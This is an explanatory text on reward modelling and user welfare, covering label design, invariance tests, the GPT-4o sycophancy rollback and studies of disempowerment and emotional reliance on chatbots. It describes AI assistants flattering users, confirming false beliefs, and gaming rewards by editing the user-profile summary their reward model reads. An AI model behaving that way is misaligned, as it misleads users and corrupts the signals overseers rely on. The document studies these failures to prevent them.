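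They considered three rules. "Partial return" counts only the points earned on the route shown. "Change in expected return" adds to this the change in the vehicle's prospects from the start of the route to its end. "Regret" measures how far each move fell short of the best one available.

Suppose a vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, so its prospects are worth 50 − 10 = 40. Each route below takes three moves, and there are no other coins worth collecting.

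| Route | Points on the route | Prospects at the end | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects a coin, ends 11 moves away | −3 + 1 = −2 | 39 | −2 + 39 − 40 = −3 | 3 |
| Heads for the destination, ends 7 moves away | −3 | 43 | −3 + 43 − 40 = 0 | 0 |

Partial return favours the detour, and the other two rules favour the direct route. Judging a chatbot is similarly ambiguous. A judge may reward only the pleasant conversation, or also consider the state it leaves the user in.

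Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing people the relevant totals, training them to use a rule, and rewording the question. For each intervention, they tested whether people's choices moved towards the intended rule and whether a reward function learned from those choices led to better play. The table shows how many people were in the intervention and control groups. The last column is a judgement from plots, not a statistical test.

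| Intervention | Intended rule | People | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing totals | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing totals | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
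| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with random events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with random events | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing the totals worked best, but it requires knowing the true reward, which a reward model is meant to learn. Training also had a strong effect within one game, but people who learned to calculate regret did not apply it more in another game, perhaps because the work had tired them. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned the easier rule.

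Rewording the question took little effort but had unreliable effects. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret, possibly because people already leaned towards regret. In the game with random events, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the vehicle's final position, but it significantly increased their use of regret instead.

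A developer who asks judges "Which reply leaves the user better off?" therefore can't assume that they will answer that question rather than a similar one. She would have to test the wording on cases where she knows the effect on the user. These studies were small and used a game with known scores. People judging real conversations would have to estimate the effects as well as apply the rule.

Language models that act as judges are also sensitive to wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading criteria around values they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, a small model rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that suppressed them. Asking judges which reply is more "supportive" could therefore bring back the flattery that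 a welfare question was supposed to remove.

### When the judge's own state affects the label

A judge who understands the question may still answer it differently at the end of a distressing shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress could change what paid annotators reward. They describe a label as confounded when it reflects the annotator's state instead of a stable judgement of the replies. They propose tests of this hypothesis but report no data showing that the effect occurs.

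They write the probability that a judge in state s prefers reply A to reply B as

P_s(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

The reward model learns from judges' choice probabilities, averaged across the states judges worked in. Suppose calm judges score a careful correction 1 point above a reply that only validates the user's feelings, and strained judges score it 1 point below. Calm judges then choose the correction 73% of the time and strained judges 27%. If 30% of labels come from strained judges, the correction wins 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59% of comparisons, and the learned score gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.37.

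Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the 59%, because averaging can cancel out random differences in mood but not a lasting shift in one direction. If colleagues share deadlines and upsetting material, their errors may also be correlated, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that their judgements are correct.

The evidence for the premise is indirect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public reports of strain concern people who label harmful content, and far fewer concern people who rank replies. The same workers may do both jobs, but public datasets rarely record what judges read earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

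They propose auditing public models for replies that validate feelings unusually strongly and early. The audit could find this pattern but not its cause, because ordinary agreement bias might also produce it. A more direct test would randomly vary the judges' working conditions and give the same judges comparable pairs under each condition.

The formula also applies when the user is the judge. Her state then depends partly on the assistant, so the bias is a source of the influence incentives described earlier as well as an error in the data.

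### Comparing label designs

The designs below differ in who judges, when they judge and what they are asked. Here, a label is "contaminated" if it relies on user beliefs or preferences that the assistant has changed.

| Design | Welfare-relevant changes it can catch | Contamination by the user's altered state |
|---|---|---|
| User, immediately | Changes she notices, such as relief or confusion | High: she judges with the beliefs and preferences the reply has just given her |
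| User, after the outcome | Also losses, false beliefs and missing skills that events have exposed | Lower for beliefs, but still high for preferences |
| Third party, immediately | False claims and pressure that are visible in the text | None directly, though the reply may mislead the third party too |
| Third party, after the outcome | Also harms the user hasn't noticed, if there is evidence of them | Low, unless the evidence is mainly her own opinion |
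| One overall choice | Any change the judge considers, mixed with style and warmth | Depends on who judges and when |
| Separate welfare question | Changes the judge recognises but might otherwise outweigh with style | Depends on who judges and when |

The household-budget conversation shows why the choice matters. If the assistant leaves the woman wrongly convinced that she can afford a car, she may rate the conversation highly at first. A third party who knows her income could object at once, and she may object herself once the payments begin. Neither might notice a misdirected rent payment until it appears on a later bank statement.

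Third parties also make mistakes, as Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers did when they judged replies to the harder misconceptions without internet access. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that third-party labels are also hard to use in longer conversations, because the prompt's author can't wait for someone else's label before continuing from the chosen reply.

Delaying a user's rating helps most when later events will test what the user has come to believe, and less when the problem is dependence. A lonely woman who gradually stops calling her friends and comes to prefer the assistant may rate it even higher after six months. A third party could notice the lost friendships only with access to private information, and would still have to decide whether her new preference was a harm or a choice to respect. Asking her before the conversations begin would avoid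 the assistant's influence but, like the initial-reward objective, could lock in her early opinions.

Asking a separate welfare question lets the developer decide how much the answer counts, whoever gives it. Suppose one reward model learns overall preference, r, another learns the answers to the welfare question, w, and the policy's reward is r + μw, where the developer sets μ. The overall scores below are those of the student's three replies in the first section, and the welfare scores are invented.

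| Reply | r | w | r + μw, with μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| Good lesson | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.55 |

The lesson now ranks first, which no penalty on the size of the change could achieve. With μ above about 0.77, the plain reply also ranks above the flattery. This works only if judges can tell the difference. The students in the debugging experiment rated the agreeing and correcting chatbots as equally helpful, so asking them immediately which had taught them more might have produced equally poor labels. Giving them another faulty program to fix would have measured their learning better.

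Such tests and delayed ratings cost too much to collect for every reply, but a developer can collect them for a small sample to check the cheaper labels. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, 100 people per assistant were enough to show how misleading the first ratings were.

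## Teaching a reward model to separate welfare-relevant changes from changes of description

A developer can get labels about welfare by asking judges which reply leaves the user better off, but a reward model trained on those labels might still learn to prefer long replies, or to rank replies differently when the user's profile is reworded. What the model can learn depends on which pairs the developer collects.

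### What comparisons can and cannot teach

A reward model gives reply A to prompt x a score r(x, A), where x includes any description of the user. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt alone, g(x), to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. A reward model could therefore score every reply to a high earner five points higher than the same reply to a low earner, and no amount of preference data would be evidence for or against this difference.

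A change that both replies cause equally cancels in the same way. Suppose two replies would both teach the woman with the household budget to plan for irregular bills, but one is friendlier. A judge's choice between them can teach the reward model about friendliness but not about the value of the lesson, which it can learn only from a pair in which one reply teaches her and the other doesn't.

Even then, we may not be able to tell from the labels what the judges valued. Suppose a reply's score is a × benefit + b × size, where size is how much the reply changes the user. A plain reply has a benefit and size of 0. A good lesson and a false assurance that she can afford a car both have a size of 1, but the lesson has a benefit of 1 and the assurance has a benefit of −1. The table compares a reward model that values benefit with one that penalises all change.

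| Pair | Score gap if a = 2, b = 0 | Score gap if a = 0, b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reply over false assurance | 2 | 2 |
| Good lesson over plain reply | 2 | −2 |

If the preference data contain only examples of harmful influence, a reward model that penalises every change in the user fits them as well as one that penalises only harmful changes. A developer who trains on such data may therefore end up with a model that penalises teaching too. Adding pairs in which a large change is good for the user rules this out.

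Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, prove a similar result about features such as length and formatting. If such a feature is perfectly correlated with quality in the training data, we cannot tell from the labels whether it influenced the judges. Real correlations are weaker, but if the preferred reply is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can still reach 80% accuracy by always favouring the longer reply.

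### Tests that change only the description

To test whether a reward model responds to a mere change of description, a developer can describe the same user in two ways, z and z′, and keep the two replies fixed. Comparing the raw scores would be misleading, because they may differ by an arbitrary g. She should compare the score gaps:

D = [r(z, A) − r(z, B)] − [r(z′, A) − r(z′, B)].

If D is 0, the rewording does not change the reward model's preference. If the gap changes from 1 to −1, D is 2 and the rewording reverses the ranking.

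Most published tests have edited the replies or the whole conversation. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on Reddit comments, using upvotes as the preference labels, and then added short statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of comments. On legal advice, one reward model preferred a comment with this prefix to the identical comment without it 98.8% of the time. The model normally ranked 79% of pairs correctly, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse comment had the prefix. With the prefix "I am black.", it fell by 15 points.

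Different base models started with different biases but had similar ones after training on the same comments, which suggests that the bias came from the data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where the replies are machine-written, more often gave the higher score to comments without a gender prefix. These results show that a few words about identity can outweigh the content of a reply. However, the prefixes describe the reply's author, so the results don't show how a reward model treats the same words in a user's profile.

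In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how dialect affects 17 reward models. They used rules to translate 1,843 prompts and both replies to each from mainstream American English into African American Language. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. One model preferred a refusal when the user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream American English, but preferred the reply that gave a PIN when the request was in African American Language.

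The translations may account for some of this drop. In earlier tests of one set of the rules, speakers of African American Language rated the output 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.0 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues compared scores for the machine-translated replies and the originals, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher. On texts that people had written and translated, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African American Language significantly higher. The loss of accuracy is still a problem for anyone whose writing resembles the translations, but it is weaker evidence that the models score the dialect lower in general.

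Other edits also affect reward models. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 kinds of edit, including paraphrasing, to test pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the benchmark and found that an ordinary reward model was 81% accurate on the original pairs but averaged 60% on the edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. The two figures are not perfectly comparable because each edit can be applied to only some of the pairs.

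D requires keeping both replies fixed and changing only the description of the user, which none of these three tests does. The tests make it likely that user descriptions matter too, but they don't measure how much.

### Adding pairs that should tie and pairs that should not

The simplest remedy is to train the reward model on edited examples that keep their original labels. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen prefixes to the replies, and kept the original label. The prefixes then had much less effect on accuracy, and the reward model still predicted people's preferences about as well as before. Training with prefixes about race also reduced the effect of prefixes about gender, though less than training with prefixes about gender did.

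This requires the developer to know which irrelevant features to vary. Liu and colleagues avoid that by mixing replies from different prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about a household budget, and the developer borrows replies from prompts about bread and French verbs. The method adds two kinds of pair:

- If one reply answers the budget question and the other is about bread, the budget reply wins.
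- If one reply is about bread and the other about French verbs, they tie, because neither helps with the budget.

A long, neatly formatted reply about bread now loses to a short one about the budget and ties with a short one about verbs. Length and formatting therefore predict the label less well, even though nobody has identified them as a problem.

Liu and colleagues expanded 700,000 preference pairs to 2.4 million, after discarding new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judged well. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. An assistant trained with the new reward model wrote replies that were 29% shorter on average and did better against GPT-4 after a correction for length.

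The method works less well against flattery. It removes features whose appeal doesn't depend on the prompt, but a reply that endorses the woman's plan to buy a car is flattering only because of what she wrote. Such a reply is also on topic, so it wins every added pair against a reply taken from another prompt. If judges preferred the flattery to a correction, that original label also stays in the data.

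Srivastava and colleagues also add pairs that should *not* tie. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer to the question, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites a reply to make one of these qualities better or worse, while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the winning label.
3. The program pairs existing replies with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
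4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Labelling some pairs as ties corrects a side effect of the rewriting. Making an explanation clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length. When the same two replies appear under an unrelated question, neither is useful but one is still longer, so labelling them as a tie trains the model not to reward length alone.

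With one base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% for an ordinary reward model, 82.5% for Liu and colleagues' method and 87.8% for Crome. Much of Crome's gain came from safety questions. Crome was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of edit from *reWordBench*, although it had not trained on them. Every version with ties did better than one without them. However, paraphrasing a reply to make a tie may accidentally change its content, and the reward model then learns to ignore a real difference.

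*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of irrelevant features from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. It puts Liu and colleagues' method in the first group and Crome in the second, though Crome's ties also weaken the influence of irrelevant features.

To use Crome for welfare, a developer would have to list effects on the user as well as qualities of the reply. One pair might differ only in whether the woman learns to plan for irregular bills. The language model that rewrites the reply could only predict whether she learns this, so the developer would have to test some of the pairs on readers. None of these experiments measured what readers learned or believed, so they don't show that the methods can separate good changes from harmful ones. The pairs may also fail to cover new ways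 of exploiting the reward model, as happened when Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model.

### Penalising dependence on an irrelevant feature

Rewriting replies is difficult when changing one feature affects everything else, as when a 100-word reply has to become a 50-word one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead sort existing examples into bins by an irrelevant feature, such as length, and penalise differences between the bins' scores. In simplified form, their loss is

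average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

where the sum covers pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With a suitable choice of settings, it is 0 only if they are the same. A second version of the method compares chosen replies only with chosen replies, and rejected ones only with rejected ones.

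In one test, the user suggested an answer but was unsure of it. The experimenters put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen reply in 80% of the training pairs and at the start of the rejected reply in the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, for 93% of the test prompts, the assistant used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies. This share fell to 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with the version that separates chosen and rejected replies.

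Wang, Zhao and colleagues call this a reduction in sycophancy, but their prompt template always had the user suggest the correct answer, so the phrase was true. An unsure user who is right may benefit from hearing so. The experiment shows that the penalty can remove a habitual phrase, but it didn't test whether the assistant would stop agreeing with users who are wrong.

Matching the distributions also does not guarantee that the ranking stays the same when the description changes. Suppose the reward model gives these scores to two replies about the car, depending on which of two equivalent words the woman's profile uses.

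| Word in her profile | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Frank reply, after subtracting 1 in the "tenant" row | Flattering reply, after subtracting 1 in the "tenant" row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tenant" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "renter" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At first, the scores in the two rows differ, so the penalty applies. Subtracting 1 from both "tenant" scores makes the two distributions identical, with one score of 2 and one of 0 in each row. The penalty disappears, yet the word "renter" still reverses the ranking. The reward model has only changed the arbitrary function g(x), which doesn't affect how well it predicts the labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that independence from a feature is necessary for a reward model to ignore it, but not sufficient. When the feature is part of the user's description, a developer would do better to penalise changes in the gap between the replies'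 scores.

### A combined loss for the budget conversation

The different kinds of pair can all contribute to one loss. Write Δ for the score gap between two replies. Then

L = Σ_S −log σ(Δ) + λ_T Σ_T −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] + λ_I Σ_I (Δ_z − Δ_z′)².

S contains pairs with a winner, including ordinary preference pairs and pairs that differ by a welfare-relevant change. T contains pairs that should tie. Srivastava and colleagues train on the terms for S and T. The last term, for I, is a simple addition to handle descriptions of the user. Each example in I has the same two replies with two equivalent descriptions, z and z′, and the term is 0 when the reward gap between the replies is the same under both descriptions.

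In this invented example, the woman wrongly believes she can afford a car, and λ_T and λ_I are both 1. The T pair and the reworded description involve no welfare-relevant change, much like the coffee entry and the yearly savings figure in earlier examples.

| Example | Desired gap | Gap before training | Loss before | Gap after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: explaining why she can't afford the car, over agreeing that she can | Above 0 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
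| T: putting coffee under "food" or under "leisure", with the same totals | 0 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| I: the same replies about the car, with "saves £100 a month" reworded as "saves £1,200 a year" | Same as for S | −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 2.71 | | 1.02 |

Before training, the reward model scored the false assurance above the correction, by a wider margin when her savings were given as a yearly figure. After training, it scored the correction higher with either description. The loss on a tie can't fall below log 2 (about 0.69), so almost all the improvement comes from the other two rows.

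The developer also needs S pairs to teach the reward model what matters, because a model that gave every reply the same score would satisfy the ties and reworded descriptions perfectly. The S pairs should include beneficial changes, such as a good lesson preferred to a plain reply, for the reason given at the start of this section. They should also include actions that the woman never notices, such as a rent payment to the wrong account. To penalise that payment, the reward model needs to receive the payment instruction as well as the assistant's message.

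### When the assistant can edit the user's profile

Some reward models also receive a written summary of the user, so the same reply can score differently for different people. This can help the model account for real differences in what people want, but it allows a new form of reward hacking if the assistant can edit the summary. The invented scores below are for two replies to the woman's question about the car.

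| Summary of the user | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Wants frank advice about money" | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "Likes to hear that her plans are sound" | 1.8 | 2.5 |

With the original summary, the assistant's best option is the frank reply, which earns 1.5. If it replaces the summary and then flatters her, it earns 2.5. It also gains 0.3 if it replaces the summary and gives the same frank reply, although neither edit changes what she wants.

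The extra 0.3 also comes from g(x), which preference labels never determine. This ambiguity is harmless unless the assistant can edit the description, in which case it can collect the arbitrary difference as reward.

Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a more general category in their survey of reward hacking, in which a model tampers with logs, tests or other channels that its evaluator relies on. They add that different behaviours can receive the same score because the evaluator discards information. This could easily happen with a summary. If the woman asks for gentler advice, an honest assistant might write that she prefers reassurance. A manipulative assistant might write the same words when she hasn't asked for gentler advice, and a reward model that received only the summary could not distinguish the two cases.

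The most direct remedy is for the developer to save a copy of the summary before the conversation and use it to score every reply, whatever the assistant writes in the live file. The flattering reply then scores 0.5 and the frank one 1.5, so the assistant gains nothing by editing the summary. If the woman says during the conversation that she has lost her job, the reward model still gets this information from her message.

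A frozen summary protects only while it stays frozen. If the edited file becomes the starting summary for the next conversation, and training rewards the assistant over both conversations, the edit can still increase the assistant's reward later. But the longer the original stays frozen, the longer any mistake in it stays in use, so the user should be able to correct it, preferably through a channel the assistant doesn't control.

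Another possible remedy is to subtract the score of a standard reply under the same summary from each reply's score. If the frank reply is the standard, its reward is 0 with either summary, which removes the extra 0.3. But the reward for flattery is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 with the original summary and 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7 with the edited one, so replacing the summary and flattering her still gets the highest reward.

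A developer could also have a separate model write the summary and reward that model for accuracy. *RLPF* (2024) trains a model to summarise a user's past activities. A frozen language model then predicts from the summary what the user did next, and the summariser is rewarded if the prediction matches the record. It is also rewarded for brevity. Since the record of the next activity already exists, the summariser can't earn reward by describing the user as easier to please than they are.

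However, an accurate summary can still help an assistant exploit someone. "Buys lottery tickets when worried about money" might predict the woman's behaviour very well. If the developer tested the summary against her future behaviour while an assistant was talking to her, the assistant could also make the summary more accurate by making her more predictable.

Freezing or separating the summary removes a reason to edit it for reward, but doesn't teach the assistant which edits are good for the user. Deleting the note that the woman supports her mother could harm the woman next month without changing the score of the current reply. A developer can treat edits as actions and build preference pairs from them. Keeping that note should score higher than deleting it. Correcting a spelling mistake in it should leave the other scores unchanged or earn a small reward of its own.

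### Deciding which details are irrelevant

All these methods rely on somebody's judgement of what should not matter. Kumar and colleagues assume that adding a prefix about race or gender never alters people's preferences. This is reasonable for most of the comments they used, but the same words in a user's question about maternity leave or a medical symptom could change which reply is best.

The same question arises in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' test of discrimination, which includes prompts asking whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. Their penalty cut the average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058. Sensitivity to age counts as discrimination in this score, just like sensitivity to race, though some doctors would consider age relevant to how much a transplant would help.

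Crome relies on a language model to list the qualities relevant to each question. This can adapt to the question better than a fixed list of forbidden features, but the model's list may omit a need that is rare in its training data. Mire and colleagues argue that researchers should work with speakers of African American Language to decide how models should treat it. They would have to ask, for example, whether a reply should use the speaker's dialect, since an invariance pair can't show whether that is respectful or patronising.

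A reward model must not ignore some user details, such as a peanut allergy. Suppose users choose between two recipes, and people without the allergy pick the one with peanut sauce 73% of the time. Allergic users never pick it, but they make up only 2% of the data. If a developer lists "has a peanut allergy" among the irrelevant profile details and strictly prevents those details from affecting scores, the reward model must give everyone the same score gap between the recipes. The peanut recipe wins 0.98 × 73% = 72% of all comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 in its favour. The reward model then favours the peanut recipe even for people who could die from eating it, while its average accuracy barely falls.

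The allergy is irrelevant when the same person asks how to divide her rent. Developers should therefore label an edit as irrelevant only for a particular question and pair of replies. If the woman's profile changes from "has a peanut allergy" to "is allergic to peanuts", the reward gap between the two recipes should stay the same. If the allergy is removed from the profile, the gap should change, and developers need an S pair in which the safe recipe wins for the allergic user. Failures on such pairs would barely change average accuracy, so developers should test them separately.

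## What deployed assistants show about changes in users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated assistant flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week for their own purposes. Evidence from deployed assistants is therefore more realistic than evidence from simulations, but it is harder to tell what caused a change in a user, or whether the user changed at all.

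### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the assistant's behaviour. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

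OpenAI did not publish the weights, but some invented scores show how this could happen.

| Reply | Primary signal | Predicted user rating | Total if ratings have a weight of 0.3 | Total if ratings have a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Frank | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The primary signal favours the frank reply throughout, but the flattering one has the higher total once the weight on ratings passes 0.6.

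Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. These signals included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training. An assistant that had learned to win approval would probably do well on such signals.

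OpenAI changed the assistant's system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some users try new versions early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

The incident shows that an assistant can become noticeably more sycophantic and still pass tests based on users' approval. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't be sure the ratings were the cause. To find out, the company would have had to train the same model with and without the new signal. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory does so in general. Neither account includes measurements of users, so we don't know how many formed a false belief or made a worse decision as a result.

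### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from a week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A change in behaviour alone doesn't count, and neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, unless the person needs that skill to see her situation accurately or act on her values. This definition therefore distinguishes a good lesson from a flattering falsehood, regardless of how much each changes the student.

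A single transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against her could distort her view of reality. If she asks it to judge whether her partner is a bad person, it could distort her value judgements. If she has it write her messages to him and sends them word for word, it could distort her actions.

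A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. However, this measure counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a human's "moderate", which matters when severe cases are rare. If 1% of all conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in twenty of them severe, this would add 0.05% of all conversations to the severe category. The highest rate of severe cases that the study found for any of the three kinds was 0.076%, for distorting reality.

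That rate is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma, McCain and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. The assistant rarely invented the false belief. More often it enthusiastically confirmed something the user already suspected, and the user built on that.

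In about 0.048% of conversations, the user's own words suggested that they had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they suggested that the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably underestimates, because most people who regret following advice don't return to the same conversation to say so.

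The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-ups was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. It was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, probably because the signs of these harms often included regret. Thumbs-downs therefore seem to reveal mainly the harms that users have noticed.

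These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies. People who seek confirmation of a theory may also be more willing to give a thumbs-up than people whose code won't run. The researchers report that the pattern was consistent across subject areas, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out other differences between users.

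To find out whether a reward model would favour such replies, they wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. For each prompt, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the one scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from more replies didn't substantially raise or lower the share that was disempowering. Using this kind of reward model therefore didn't reproduce the preference for disempowering replies that users' raw ratings suggest, but it didn't do much to reduce such replies either. The test used artificial prompts, and the model that graded the replies sometimes graded apparently similar replies differently.

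### The ChatGPT trial and the study of ChatGPT use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in two ways, one of which was a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial, in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

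The table gives the regression coefficients for some of the final outcomes, adjusted for each person's earlier score and daily time with the chatbot. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
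| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More daily time with the chatbot | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The effects of voice and topic were small compared with the spread of loneliness scores at the start, which had a standard deviation of 0.77. The adjustment for daily time also complicates the comparison, because giving the assistant a voice affected how long people talked to it. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. If talking longer makes people lonelier, comparing them at equal durations leaves out part of the voice's effect.

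Participants finished the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues note. In discussing risks, they were most concerned about the link between heavy use and worse outcomes. Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show which caused which.

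In the other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues observed how people already used ChatGPT. They ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, affection or a user seeking support, surveyed over 4,000 users, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of these heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small group triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide a large effect on a few, as it did for the simulated vulnerable users described earlier.

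In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, text conversations contained more of them. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A developer with only the usage data might have concluded that voice made people more emotional, and penalised it.

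### Later trials of warmth, wellbeing and memory

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much an assistant behaved like a friend by adding or subtracting a pattern in a language model's internal activity. This produced five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and completed a final survey a month later.

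In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, people reported feeling increasingly sad when conversations ended, and that sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. They also felt less understood by the assistant as time went on. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

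Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like a friendly assistant in the long run. Ratings collected after a month would correct that error, but they wouldn't show that users had become more attached, because attachment grew while liking fell. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, since people grow attached to friends too, but there was little sign in this trial that users benefited much from it.

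An assistant can also change users for the better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, as one would expect when students get to know each other, but it fell significantly faster among those offered the app. Without the comparison group, the app's effect would have looked larger than it was.

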